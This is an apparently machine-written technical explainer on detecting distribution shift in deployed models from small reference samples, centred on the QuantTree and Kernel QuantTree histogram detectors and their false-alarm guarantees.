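# Detecting distribution shift in deployed models from small reference samples

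## What a shift detector does and how its errors are measured

Distribution shift detection is the statistical problem of deciding whether new data come from the same source as old data. In machine learning, the data are usually the inputs or outputs of a deployed model, and the concern is that the model is now being used on a different population from the one it was trained on. A shift detector compares new observations with a reference sample, which is a set of observations from normal operation, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would plausibly explain.

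Operators often can't check a model's answers directly because the correct answers (labels) arrive late or never, which makes a shift detector more useful. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) say that tracking the data is common practice for this reason, but that detecting a shift doesn't show how it affected the model.

Reference samples are often small. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI scribe, a program that drafts clinical notes, which has hardly any history because a hospital has just installed it. Reference data is scarce again after every true alarm, because the operator has to set the detector up again on data from the new conditions. *Nonparametric and Online Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams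 using QuantTree* (Frittoli, Carrera and Boracchi, 2022) includes a method designed for that situation.

Consider, then, a classifier that has recently gone into service. Its operator has stored 64 vectors from the first uneventful days, or 128, or at best 256. Each vector holds 16 numbers, which may be the raw input or something computed from it. New vectors keep arriving without labels, and the operator wants to know whether they still resemble the stored ones. (The three sample sizes, and 16 as one of the dimensions, match experiments by Frittoli and colleagues.)

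### The change model

Write X₁, X₂, … for the new vectors. The standard model has a single change after an unknown time τ:

X_t ~ P for t ≤ τ, and X_t ~ Q for t > τ.

Every vector is an independent draw. The operator knows neither P nor Q, and a change may never occur, in which case τ is infinite. The operator's only information about P comes from the reference sample, which consists of N further independent draws from P.

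This is a simplification in at least two ways. Real shifts can be gradual, and successive observations from a sensor or a user tend to resemble each other. Frittoli and colleagues say that time series typically satisfy the independence assumption after some preprocessing, but this is optimistic for some series. The false-alarm guarantee in *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) doesn't require independence, but the user must specify in some other way what counts as normal.

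The model also does not specify what kind of change has occurred. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and correct labels stays the same. In label shift, the classes become more or less frequent, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. In concept shift, the relation itself changes, so the same input now has a different correct label. A detector that receives only inputs can respond to covariate shift, and to label shift when the classes differ in their inputs, but it can respond to concept shift only if the input distribution also changes. (Work on data streams often uses "concept drift" more loosely, for any change in the process that generates the data.) Leest and colleagues stress that a changed population and a data-integrity problem in the pipeline can produce the same observed shift, so an alarm does not distinguish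 between them. Retraining the model is not the remedy when, for example, a column has started to arrive in the wrong units.

### Three parts and two modes

*QuantTree* (Boracchi, Carrera and colleagues, 2018) breaks most change detectors into three parts: a description of the reference data, a statistic that measures how badly new data fit the description, and a rule for deciding when the misfit is too large. The rule is nearly always a threshold. For the classifier with 64 stored vectors, the description might divide the space into eight regions with eight stored vectors in each. The statistic could add up the gaps between the number of new vectors in each region and the number expected there. The threshold would be a value that this sum exceeds only one time in twenty when nothing has changed. Some detectors use the stored vectors themselves as the description and compare each new vector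 with them directly.

Most of the difficulty is in setting the threshold. The operator needs to know the statistic's distribution when there is no shift, but for most statistics on multivariate data, that distribution depends on P, which is unknown.

Detectors run in either batch or online mode. In batch mode, the operator waits for ν (nu) new observations, tests them together, discards them and waits for the next ν. In online mode, the detector updates its statistic after every observation and can raise an alarm after any of them. Batch tests are simpler to calibrate because one threshold serves for every batch, whereas an online statistic accumulates evidence and its threshold generally has to change over time. But Frittoli and colleagues note that batch tests don't use earlier data and usually perform worse than online ones.

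Choosing a batch size also involves a trade-off. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* describes tests of two monitoring packages, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, on a switch from one collection of aerial images to another.

Detectors generally caught more shifts with larger windows. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) also distinguishes two delays that grow with window size: the time to collect enough observations and the time to compute the test. It measures only computation time, since collection time depends on how fast data arrive. For an operator whose classifier processes forty cases a day, collection time is likely to matter far more.

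### False positives and power

The false positive rate is the probability that a test on one batch raises an alarm when nothing has changed. At a rate of 5%, about 50 of every 1,000 batches drawn from P would set off the alarm. Statistics built from counts take only discrete values, so there may be no threshold that gives exactly 5%. Boracchi and colleagues therefore require only that the rate not exceed its target. The target may hold for the operator's particular reference sample, or only on average over the samples the operator might have drawn, and this difference matters a lot when N is 64.

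Power is the probability that a test raises an alarm when a given change has occurred. In *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, Song (2026) simulated 500 sequences of 120 five-dimensional Gaussian vectors in which the mean of one coordinate rose by 0.8 standard deviations halfway along. A scan for the largest difference in any coordinate's mean, with its threshold set for 5% false positives, flagged 89.4% of the sequences, so its power against that change was 0.894. The same scan would have a different power against a change in the correlation between coordinates.

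A detector that always raises an alarm has a power of 1, so a power figure means little without the false positive rate. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, found that a commonly used detector, the population stability index (PSI), comes close to this with small batches. PSI compares the shares of old and new data in each bin of a histogram, and firms conventionally treat a value above 0.2 as a shift, whatever the batch size. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no shift. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, on an average of 1.6 days with batches of 200, and on no days with batches of 300.

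Arithmetic explains much of this. With ten bins, a large reference and no change, the PSI of one feature averages roughly 9/ν, which is 0.18 at ν = 50, and Singh's data have 14 features. The preprint is weak evidence for much else. It uses one dataset and five random seeds, and its tables show the same false-alarm counts with and without a correction for multiple tests, although the text reports that the correction reduced them substantially.

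### From one test to a monitor

Monitoring a model involves repeated tests. Suppose each batch from P has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, independently of the other batches. The number of batches up to and including the first false alarm then follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/0.05 = 20. At one batch a day, a false alarm occurs about every three weeks on average. The wait varies considerably. The chance of at least one false alarm passes 50% at the 14th batch and reaches 64% by the 20th.

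The natural measure of false alarms for a monitor is the average run length, ARL0, which is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing changes. For batches of ν observations and a false positive rate of α per batch, ARL0 is ν/α, so batches of 32 at a 5% rate give 32/0.05 = 640 observations. Frittoli and colleagues prove that this formula is exact when the false positive rate is α for the particular reference sample in use, and a lower bound when the rate is α only on average over reference samples. An operator who wants an ARL0 of 5,000 observations with batches of 32 must run each test at a false positive rate of 32/5,000, or 0.64%, which reduces the test's power.

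A monitor with an ARL0 of 500 can easily raise a false alarm within its first 500 observations. Frittoli and colleagues set their online thresholds so that the chance of a false alarm at each observation, given none so far, is always 1/ARL0. The chance of a false alarm by observation t is then 1 − (1 − 1/ARL0)^t. By observation 500, this is 63% for an ARL0 of 500, 39% for 1,000, 22% for 2,000 and 9.5% for 5,000. Such a monitor is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, however large its ARL0. Song lists two stricter requirements that an operator can set instead, which cap the probability of a false alarm either before a fixed horizon or over the entire life of the stream.

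Shin and colleagues use "false alarm rate" for the reciprocal of the average run length, while Frittoli and colleagues use it for the share of streams in which an alarm comes before the change. Both quantities differ from the false positive rate of a single test.

### Detection delay

Detection delay is the number of observations between the change and the alarm. Suppose the classifier's inputs change after observation 500 and the operator tests batches of 32. The 16th batch, which covers observations 481 to 512, contains 20 vectors from before the change and 12 from after it. If that batch raises no alarm and each later batch has a 40% chance of raising one, the alarm takes 2.5 more batches on average, so the expected delay is 12 + 2.5 × 32 = 92 observations. An online detector could react sooner because it doesn't have to wait for a batch to fill.

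Average delays normally exclude runs in which the detector raised a false alarm before the change. Zhou and colleagues define expected delay as an average given that the alarm comes after the change, and Frittoli and colleagues exclude streams with earlier alarms. Delays can therefore be compared fairly only between detectors with the same ARL0. Shin and colleagues also use worst-case criteria. One uses the average delay at the change time that makes it longest, and a stricter one also assumes the least favourable data before the change.

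A higher threshold lengthens both the ARL0 and the delay, and the right balance depends on what an alarm triggers. Frittoli and colleagues consider factories, where a false alarm can lead to the replacement of working machinery and a late alarm can lead to a breakdown. They advise fixing the number of false alarms the budget allows and then minimizing the delay.

### The size of a change

Power and delay both refer to "a given change", so comparisons need some way of saying how large a change is. In one dimension an operator can count standard deviations. It is less obvious how to match a change in 4 dimensions with one in 64. Alippi, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams*, use the symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence:

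sKL(P, Q) = KL(P, Q) + KL(Q, P),

where KL(P, Q) is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over draws x from P, and p and q are the two densities. The logarithm measures how strongly a single observation favours P over Q. The sum of the two directions is zero when P and Q are the same and grows as they become easier to tell apart. Alippi and colleagues justify the choice by a classical result, Stein's lemma, which ties the Kullback-Leibler divergence to the best power that any test between two known distributions can reach.

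When the mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian moves by δ standard deviations, each direction of the KL divergence contributes δ²/2, so sKL = δ². An sKL of 1 is therefore a shift of one standard deviation, which is large for one variable. The difference between the mean of 64 stored values and the mean of 32 new ones has a standard error of about 0.22 standard deviations, so the shift is more than four standard errors. If the same sKL of 1 is spread evenly over 16 independent coordinates, each mean moves by only a quarter of a standard deviation, or roughly one standard error.

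### Three meanings of "non-parametric"

The word "non-parametric" appears in the titles and abstracts of most of this literature, but it can refer to different properties. In Song's strict sense, a non-parametric model does not assume that the data come from a family of distributions with a fixed, finite number of parameters. A detector that assumes Gaussian data is therefore parametric. In 16 dimensions, it must estimate 16 means and 136 variances and covariances, which are hard to estimate accurately from 64 vectors even if the data are Gaussian.

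A statistic is distribution-free if, when nothing has changed, its distribution is the same for every P in the class under consideration. This solves the threshold problem, because an operator can find the threshold once, by calculation or simulation, without knowing P. If the distribution is the same only in the limit of large samples, the false positive rate at N = 64 may differ from the intended rate.

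A detector can also be omnibus, meaning that the discrepancy it targets is zero only when P and Q are identical, so in principle it can detect any kind of change. Song uses a rank test published by Pettitt in 1979 to show that a distribution-free test need not be omnibus. The test pools the old and new values of a single continuous variable and ranks them. If nothing has changed, every ordering is equally likely whatever P is, which makes the test distribution-free. For example, with four old values and two new ones, the new ones take the top two places with probability 1/15. But the test responds mainly to changes in location. If the new values keep the same centre but spread out to three times the width, they land at both ends of the ranking, and their average rank barely changes.

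The reverse is just as common. The maximum mean discrepancy, a distance computed from average similarities between observations, is omnibus for suitable choices of similarity. But its distribution under no change generally depends on P, so the operator has to find the threshold by other means, such as reshuffling the data. An omnibus test can also have low power, because with 64 reference vectors a real discrepancy can be well below the sampling noise.

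## QuantTree: equal-probability bins with thresholds fixed in advance

The eight-region description sketched earlier for the classifier was a histogram, whose regions are called bins. That example left open how to draw them.

The textbook histogram cuts every axis into intervals, so the number of bins grows exponentially with the dimension. With m intervals on each of d axes, it has m^d bins. Ten intervals give 10 bins for one variable, 100 for two, and 10^16 for the 16 numbers in each of the classifier's vectors. Even a single cut per axis gives 2^16 = 65,536 bins, and the operator has only 64 reference vectors to put in them. If the coordinates are independent and every cut is at the median, a new vector from P has less than one chance in a thousand of landing in a bin that holds any reference vector, so normal data would look as unusual as changed data.

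An obvious solution is to place the bins according to the reference sample. Dasu and colleagues did this in 2006 with the kdq-tree, which keeps the number of bins manageable by requiring a minimum number of reference points in each. *Concept Drift Detection via Equal Intensity k-means Space Partitioning* (2020) describes how they measured the discrepancy with the Kullback-Leibler divergence and judged it by bootstrapping, which means drawing many artificial samples from the available data to see how much the measure varies by chance. The operator therefore has to compute a new threshold for every dataset, using the same scarce data. QuantTree, introduced by Boracchi and colleagues in 2018, lets the operator choose the number of bins and look up the threshold before seeing any data.

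### Building the bins

The operator chooses a number of bins K and a target share π_k for each bin, usually 1/K. With N = 64 reference vectors and K = 4 bins with equal shares, each bin must hold 16 vectors. QuantTree then constructs the bins as follows.

1. Pick one of the 16 coordinates at random, and toss a coin to choose its lower or upper tail.
2. Sort the reference vectors by that coordinate. For a lower tail, find the 16th smallest value. The first bin is every point in the space whose coordinate is at or below that value.
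3. Remove this region and the 16 reference vectors in it, which leaves 48.
4. Repeat with a new random coordinate and a new coin toss, using only the remaining vectors and the remaining space. After three cuts, whatever is left is the fourth bin, and it holds the last 16 vectors.

Suppose the first cut takes the lower tail of coordinate 7, at −0.6, and the second takes the upper tail of coordinate 3, at 1.1. Bin 1 contains every vector with coordinate 7 at or below −0.6. Bin 2 contains every other vector with coordinate 3 at or above 1.1. To place a new vector, the detector checks the conditions in order and stops at the first one that holds, so it needs at most three comparisons.

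Sorting takes up most of the construction time, which grows roughly as K·N·log N and doesn't depend on d. Every cut splits off one finished bin, so the tree is as unbalanced as possible. Boracchi's lecture slides *QuanTrees* (2023) list this as a weakness compared with balanced trees, which place a vector in fewer comparisons, but the difference hardly matters with a few dozen bins.

### Why the threshold does not depend on the data

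Boracchi's slides distinguish the share of reference vectors in a bin from the true probability p_k that a new vector from P falls in that bin. The construction makes the share exactly a quarter here. The probability p_k is generally not a quarter, and the operator can't calculate it without knowing P. But we can calculate exactly how p_k varies from one reference sample to another, which is enough to fix the thresholds in advance.

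The first cut splits on a coordinate with cumulative distribution function F, so F(z) is the probability that the coordinate is at most z. The cut is at the 16th smallest of the 64 reference values, and p₁, the probability of falling at or below it, is F evaluated there. If the coordinate is continuous, applying F to the reference values turns them into 64 independent draws from the uniform distribution on [0, 1], whatever F is. F also keeps the values in order, so p₁ has the same distribution as the 16th smallest of 64 independent uniform draws, regardless of the coordinate's skewness, heavy tails or correlation with other coordinates.

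The 16th smallest of 64 uniform numbers follows a Beta(16, 49) distribution. In general, the probability cut off with L of M reference vectors follows a Beta(L, M − L + 1) distribution.

The later bins need one more step. The 48 vectors outside bin 1 are independent draws from P restricted to the region outside bin 1. The same argument therefore applies to them, and the fraction of the remaining probability that bin 2 takes follows Beta(16, 33). The fraction that bin 3 takes of what is then left follows Beta(16, 17). Boracchi and colleagues prove that these fractions are independent of each other. Writing them as q₁, q₂ and q₃,

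p₁ = q₁, p₂ = (1 − q₁)q₂, p₃ = (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)q₃, p₄ = (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃).

Frittoli and colleagues noticed that this is a "stick-breaking" process. Someone snaps a random fraction off a stick of length 1, then a random fraction off the remainder, and so on. When the fractions follow Beta distributions with suitably matched parameters, the lengths of the pieces jointly follow a Dirichlet distribution, which is a standard distribution over sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. The parameters do match, which gives

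(p₁, …, p_K) ~ Dirichlet(π₁N, π₂N, …, π_K N + 1).

The +1 arises because 64 points divide a line into 65 gaps, including the two open ends. Each cut passes through a reference point and separates 16 gaps from the rest, so the last bin has 17.

For the classifier, the bin probabilities follow a Dirichlet(16, 16, 16, 17) distribution. Each bin's mean probability is its parameter divided by the total, which gives 16/65 = 0.246 for the first three bins and 17/65 = 0.262 for the last. The standard deviation for the first three is √(16·49/(65²·66)) = 0.053. A bin that holds exactly a quarter of the reference sample will typically hold between 19% and 30% of new normal data, and occasionally as little as 14% or as much as 35%.

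Given the true bin probabilities, the counts y₁, …, y_K in a batch of ν new vectors follow a multinomial distribution, like the counts from ν rolls of a loaded K-sided die. Neither the distribution of the bin probabilities nor the distribution of the counts given those probabilities depends on P or the dimension d. The counts therefore have the same distribution whether the data come from a two-dimensional Gaussian or an unknown 16-dimensional distribution, so any statistic computed from the counts alone is distribution-free. This holds exactly at N = 64, without a large-sample approximation.

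Holcombe (2025), in *The Building Blocks of Classical Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing Procedures*, traces much of this theory to work on tolerance regions by Wilks in 1942, Wald in 1943 and Tukey in 1947. They showed that N reference points can divide a space of any dimension into N + 1 "statistically equivalent blocks", whose probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to 1. Three of the classifier's four bins are unions of 16 blocks and the last is a union of 17. Adding the parameters within each bin gives the same Dirichlet(16, 16, 16, 17).

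Holcombe also cites Wilks's result that, when nothing has changed, every way of distributing the new points among the blocks is equally likely, which makes some exact calculations easy. For example, a batch of 32 normal vectors has a 0.07% chance of missing the first bin entirely, compared with 0.01% if that bin's probability were known to be exactly a quarter. A threshold has to allow for this extra variation, which comes from the reference sample, not from a shift.

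### From counts to an alarm

Boracchi and colleagues use two statistics. The Pearson statistic is

T_P = Σ (y_k − νπ_k)² / (νπ_k),

and the total variation statistic is

T_TV = ½ Σ |y_k − νπ_k|,

with both sums running over the K bins. In each case νπ_k is the number of new vectors that the target share would put in bin k.

Suppose a batch of 32 vectors puts 14, 7, 6 and 5 vectors in the classifier's four bins, each with a target of 8. The gaps are 6, −1, −2 and −3. The Pearson statistic is (36 + 1 + 4 + 9)/8 = 6.25. The total variation statistic is (6 + 1 + 2 + 3)/2 = 6, the number of vectors that would have to change bins to make the split even. The Pearson statistic squares the gaps, so it gives more weight to one badly overfull bin than to several slightly overfull ones.

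To find the threshold, the operator can simulate the whole procedure with any convenient distribution in place of P, because the threshold doesn't depend on which one is used. Boracchi and colleagues use single numbers drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. For the classifier, each round of the simulation draws 64 numbers, builds four bins from them, draws 32 more numbers, counts how many fall in each bin and computes the statistic. After many rounds (they ran 2.5 million for each setting), the threshold for a false positive rate of α is the smallest simulated value that at most a fraction α of the others exceed. By a rough calculation, the classifier's 5% threshold for the Pearson statistic is between 11 and 12, so the batch above is not unusual.

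Because the bin probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution, the simulation can draw them directly and then draw the counts from the multinomial, instead of building histograms. Frittoli and colleagues found that this cut the running time of their simulations by 25% when they computed thresholds for an online version of the detector, where each round follows a stream for thousands of observations.

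Computing the thresholds doesn't require the operator's data, so they can be published in a table. For N = 4,096, batches of 64 vectors and 32 equal-probability bins, the Pearson thresholds are 46 for a false positive rate of 5%, 54 for 1% and 64 for 0.1%. Fixing the thresholds in advance helps when reference data are scarce, because QuantTree can use the whole reference sample to build the bins, whereas a detector that sets its threshold by bootstrapping often has to hold back part of it.

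However, the 5% guarantee is marginal. It holds only on average over reference samples, because each round of the simulation draws a new one.

Both statistics compare the counts with the target shares π_k, but the Dirichlet means of the bin probabilities are slightly different. Frittoli and colleagues therefore replace the targets with the means, π_k N/(N + 1) for every bin but the last and (π_K N + 1)/(N + 1) for the last. With four bins and 64 vectors, this changes 0.25 to 0.246 for the first three bins and 0.262 for the last. The correction matters more with 32 bins and 64 vectors, because the last bin's expected probability is 3/65 and every other bin's is 2/65. The uncorrected statistic still has the right false positive rate, since the simulation contains the same mismatch, but it measures distance from slightly wrong expected probabilities.

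### The 2018 experiments

QuantTree's false positive guarantee is proved mathematically, so experiments can only confirm that it holds in practice. The theorem covers only the case in which the distribution has not changed, so the claim that QuantTree has good power to detect shifts rests on experiments.

Boracchi and colleagues used Gaussian data in 2, 8, 32 and 64 dimensions. In each dimension they generated 250 distributions with random covariances and paired each with a rotated and shifted copy of itself, with an sKL of 1 between the two. They also used four real datasets, with 9 to 50 dimensions, on particle physics, protein structure, faults in electric drives and credit card fraud. These datasets contain no labelled changes, so the researchers created 150 in each by adding random shifts. For every change they tested 100 batches from before it and 100 from after it, with a target false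 positive rate of 5%.

The QuantTree experiments all used two setups, a reference sample of 4,096 with batches of 64 and a reference sample of 16,384 with batches of 256. Each setup had versions with 32 and 128 bins.

Some of the competing detectors used the same QuantTree bins and differed only in the threshold, which came from either the textbook chi-square approximation or bootstrapping. Two others divided the space differently and used bootstrapped thresholds. The Voronoi detector picked K reference vectors at random as centres and assigned every point to the nearest one, while the density tree chose its cuts to approximate the density of P. On the Gaussian data, another detector fitted a Gaussian to the reference sample and monitored the likelihood of new batches. It served as an ideal benchmark because it assumed the correct family.

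The simulated thresholds kept the average false positive rate below 5% in every dimension and on the real data. The chi-square thresholds gave too many false positives with the smaller reference sample, and the rates from bootstrapped thresholds varied more from case to case. The Gaussian detector also missed its target rate, because its t-test required Gaussian likelihoods and the ones it monitored were not. All the detectors lost power as the dimension grew. QuantTree's bins gave higher power than the Voronoi cells or the density tree on both the Gaussian and the real data.

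Later tests by the same group support the results on false alarms. *Kernel QuantTree* (Stucchi, Rizzo and colleagues, 2023) tested QuantTree in 14 settings with up to 50 dimensions, using 4,096 reference vectors, 16 bins and batches of 128. With a 5% target, QuantTree's average false positive rate was between 4.80% and 5.04% in every setting. The density tree, which used a bootstrapped threshold, always had a rate between 7.5% and 7.9%.

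QuantTree's advantage in power looks less secure. Stucchi and colleagues measured detection by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen changed batch has a higher statistic than a randomly chosen unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the measure doesn't depend on the threshold. Five of their 14 settings used sensor recordings of flying insects whose behaviour really changed with temperature. On all five, the density tree's AUC was 1.00 to two decimals, while QuantTree's ranged from 0.98 to 1.00, or from 0.90 to 1.00 when the researchers rotated the data first. Across all the settings, the two methods had nearly the same average rank when neither used the rotation. QuantTree did much better on several datasets where the researchers had created the change themselves by shifting the data, as they had in 2018. Its lead may therefore depend partly on the kind of change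 tested.

The "small" reference sample in the 2018 paper had 4,096 vectors, or 128 per bin with 32 bins. At that size, the true probability of a bin typically differs from its target by about 9%. For the classifier, with 64 vectors and four bins, the typical difference is about 22%. The proof applies to both, but the paper's power results do not carry over to the classifier.

### Repeated values and coarse statistics

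The proof requires continuous data, in which no two vectors share a value, but many real variables have repeated values. If one coordinate is a flag that equals 0 in 40 of the classifier's 64 vectors, a cut meant to take the 16 lowest values will take all 40, and the Dirichlet parameters will no longer describe the bins. Rounded measurements cause the same problem, as do a model's confidence scores when many of them are exactly 1.

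Boracchi and colleagues found tied values in two of their four real datasets and added a tiny amount of random noise to break the ties. Frittoli and colleagues did the same for four of their seven. The noise restores the guarantee as long as the operator also adds it to the new vectors. But a cut that falls among 40 identical zeros separates them by noise alone, so it contributes little to detecting a shift.

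Count statistics are also discrete, so the actual false positive rate is often below its target. This affects total variation more than Pearson, which takes more distinct values because it squares the deviations. In the 2018 setting with 128 bins and batches of 64, the target count is half a vector per bin, and the total variation statistic equals half the number of empty bins. Its thresholds for false positive rates of 5%, 1% and 0.1% are 41, 42 and 43. Each additional empty bin raises the statistic by 0.5, so an operator has very few rates to choose from between 5% and 0.1%.

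A test that is stricter than intended raises fewer false alarms but has less power to detect shifts. If the actual false positive rate is 4% when the operator wanted 5%, the ARL0 is a quarter longer than planned, and the test misses some shifts it would have detected at 5%. Stucchi and colleagues also saw this effect with the Pearson statistic, where the false positive rate was lower with 32 bins and batches of 64 than with 16 bins and batches of 128.

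Bin counts also don't reflect changes within a bin. Frittoli and colleagues call histogram statistics "totally blind" to such changes, and Boracchi's slides show an example in which the data move within one bin and no count changes. QuantTree is therefore distribution-free but not strictly omnibus, although the 2018 paper presents it as a test for any change in distribution. Using few bins makes this worse in high dimensions. Three cuts involve at most three of the classifier's 16 coordinates. If the other 13 change completely while the joint distribution of those three stays the same, the detector is no more likely to raise an alarm than if nothing had changed.

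### The direction of the cuts

Every QuantTree cut is perpendicular to an axis, so its power depends on how the data are oriented relative to the axes. Suppose two coordinates are each Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If only the correlation disappears, the first bin's probability stays the same because that bin depends on one coordinate. Later bins can detect the change only indirectly. A cut on the difference between the two coordinates would detect it directly, because the standard deviation of the difference rises from 0.45 to 1.41. A tail bin that held 25% of the data before the change would hold about 42% after it.

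The usual remedy is principal component analysis (PCA), which rotates the data so that the axes follow the directions of greatest and least variance. In this example the rotated axes would be the sum and the difference. Boracchi and colleagues applied PCA before building their trees because they found it improved detection. Stucchi and colleagues, who call the axis-aligned cuts a fundamental limitation of QuantTree, compared results with and without PCA. It raised QuantTree's AUC from 0.70 to 0.87 on the credit card data and from 0.86 to 1.00 on the electric drives, but lowered it from 0.98 to 0.90 on one of the insect changes. An operator who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect can't tell in advance whether PCA will improve detection or worsen it.

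PCA can also undermine the guarantee. Holcombe warns that the rule for cutting the space should be settled before anyone looks at the data, because a rule chosen afterwards can give the blocks a different distribution. *Multivariate spacings based on data depth* (2008) likewise notes that Tukey's construction requires the shape of the blocks to be decided beforehand. An operator who computes the principal components from the same vectors that define the bins violates this requirement.

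The damage seems to be negligible with thousands of reference vectors. In the experiments of Stucchi and colleagues, QuantTree's false positive rate after PCA stayed between 4.81% and 5.01%. But the damage is unlikely to be negligible with 64 vectors in 16 dimensions. If the 16 coordinates are independent and have equal variance, PCA will pick out the direction in which these 64 vectors happen to vary least, and their variance along it will be only about 30% of the variance of new vectors. A tail bin cut there to hold a quarter of the reference sample would hold more than a third of new normal data, and the published threshold is not corrected for this difference.

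An operator can avoid the problem by fitting the rotation to separate data, such as the model's training set, if those data resemble normal operation closely enough to give useful directions. The false positive rate holds even if the rotation isn't optimal, as long as it is fixed before the reference vectors are used to place the cuts. Stucchi and colleagues instead replace the straight cuts with curved ones that give the same result however the data are rotated.

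## Other ways to divide the space, and how many bins to use

QuantTree's guarantee also holds for cuts that aren't perpendicular to an axis. The detector can use any function that turns a vector into a single number, provided the operator fixes the function before looking at the reference sample. The detector then sorts the reference vectors by that number and cuts off the lowest 16 of 64, as it did with a single coordinate. Kernel QuantTree, which Stucchi and colleagues introduced in 2023, sorts by distance from a centre.

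### Bins built from distances

For the classifier with 64 reference vectors and four bins, Kernel QuantTree picks one reference vector as a centre and measures the distance from it to every reference vector. The 16th smallest distance becomes the radius of a ball around the centre, and the first bin is everything inside that ball. The method removes those 16 vectors, picks a new centre from the other 48 and repeats. After three rounds, the fourth, residual bin is everything outside all three balls.

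The squared distance from a centre c is

f(x) = (x − c)ᵀ A (x − c),

where the matrix A sets how much each direction counts. Stucchi and colleagues try three versions.

- The Euclidean distance uses the identity matrix, so every direction counts equally.
- The Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of the reference sample's covariance matrix, so a step counts for more in a direction where normal data vary little.
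- The weighted Mahalanobis distance is for data with several clusters. It fits a mixture of four Gaussians to the reference sample and averages their inverse covariance matrices. A Gaussian has more weight if it is a large component of the mixture and if the path from x to c runs through its part of the space.

If two coordinates each have standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.9 and the centre is (0, 0), then the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same Euclidean distance from the centre. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are about 1.05 and 20. The second is much larger because normal data almost never have one coordinate high and the other low.

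Stucchi and colleagues also give two rules for choosing centres. One maximizes information gain by choosing the ball that splits the remaining reference vectors into the two most compact groups. It measures the spread of a group B by the entropy of a Gaussian with the same covariance, ½ log((2πe)^d det cov(B)). This rule fails for the classifier because the covariance matrix of 16 vectors in 16 dimensions always has determinant zero, so the entropy is minus infinity for every candidate ball.

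The other rule minimizes the Gini index of the distances to the centre, a measure of inequality that is zero when all the distances are equal. Stucchi and colleagues' claim that this avoids centres in sparse regions is doubtful, because all the other vectors are about equally far from an outlier. For standard Gaussian data in one dimension, the index is about 0.64 for a centre at the mean and roughly a third for one three standard deviations out, so minimizing it favours the outlier. The choice of rule hardly mattered in their experiments, where detection scores under the two rules differed by less than 0.01.

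Rotating or translating the data changes none of these distances, and Stucchi and colleagues prove that the chosen centres, the bins and the statistic stay the same too. The operator therefore doesn't have to decide whether to apply PCA first. With the weighted distance, placing a new vector takes on the order of K·M·d² operations, where M is the number of Gaussians. For the classifier that is about 4,000 operations, whereas QuantTree needs at most three comparisons. The weighted distance is still fast enough for streams, and Nogara Notarianni, Leveni and colleagues (2024) run the same bins online in *Change Detection in Multivariate data streams*.

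### How well the curved bins detect changes

Stucchi and colleagues compared ten detectors, counting variants separately, in the 14 settings described earlier and ranked them by AUC, with 1 as the best rank. The weighted Mahalanobis version had an average rank of 2.98 and the plain Mahalanobis version 3.82. QuantTree with PCA came next at 4.93, and QuantTree without PCA averaged 5.24.

The largest gain was on the credit card data, where the weighted version had an AUC of 1.00, compared with 0.78 for plain Mahalanobis and 0.87 for QuantTree with PCA. On the particle data, the two Mahalanobis versions had AUCs of 0.99 and 0.98, compared with 0.93 for QuantTree with PCA.

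The Euclidean version did badly, with an average rank of 7.08. On the seven real datasets with an artificially added shift, its AUC was between 0.54 and 0.65, not far above guessing. A likely reason is that it gives little weight to shifts along directions in which normal data hardly vary, while the Mahalanobis distance magnifies them.

Stucchi and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶ for the weighted version's lead. But they ran each of 14 settings 500 times, and repetition makes a p-value small without showing that the lead would hold on other data. On the five real changes, which come from the insect data, the density tree did at least as well as the weighted version.

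### What the distribution-free theorem assumes

Stucchi and colleagues state that bin counts are distribution-free for any measurable functions f, so Kernel QuantTree can use QuantTree's published thresholds. Their proof fixes f before considering independent draws from P, so f can't depend on the reference vectors. QuantTree meets this condition because, as Boracchi and colleagues define it, the algorithm picks the coordinate and the tail at random. Kernel QuantTree doesn't, because it chooses one reference vector as the centre by examining the others, and both Mahalanobis distances use covariances estimated from the same sample.

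The problem would be mildest if the method picked its centres at random. A centre is at distance zero from itself, so it always counts as one of the vectors in its own ball. A ball meant to cut off L of M vectors therefore cuts off L − 1 of the other M − 1, and its probability follows Beta(L − 1, M − L + 1), not Beta(L, M − L + 1). With 4,096 vectors and 16 bins, the difference is negligible. With 64 vectors and 16 bins, the residual bin would hold 13.7% of new normal data on average, compared with the 7.7% that the thresholds are based on. With 64 vectors and four bins, the figures are 28.0% and 26.2%. This error is easy to correct because the new distribution doesn't depend on P either, so the operator can simulate thresholds from it.

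The estimated covariance is a bigger problem. Because the reference vectors also set the scale for measuring distance, they appear closer together than they should. For Gaussian data in 16 dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance of 64 reference vectors from their own mean averages about 16, but for new vectors it averages about 22. More new vectors than expected therefore fall outside the balls, even when the distribution hasn't changed.

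Experiments in the paper's supplement measured the effect on false alarms, using reference vectors from a single Gaussian in 128 dimensions and a target rate of 5%. With 4,096 reference vectors, the false positive rate was 16.5% for the Mahalanobis version and 77.7% for the weighted Mahalanobis version. The Euclidean version, which estimates no covariance, had a rate of 4.9%. With 16,384 reference vectors, the two Mahalanobis rates fell to 5.3% and 5.5%.

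Stucchi and colleagues blame the weighted version's failure on badly conditioned covariance matrices, which are nearly flat in some directions. Their measurements don't support this very well. The average condition number was 344 with the smaller sample and 307 with the larger one, a small change compared with the fall from 77.7% to 5.5%. Reusing the reference sample explains the pattern better, and this explanation also applies to the plain Mahalanobis version, which has no mixture to fit.

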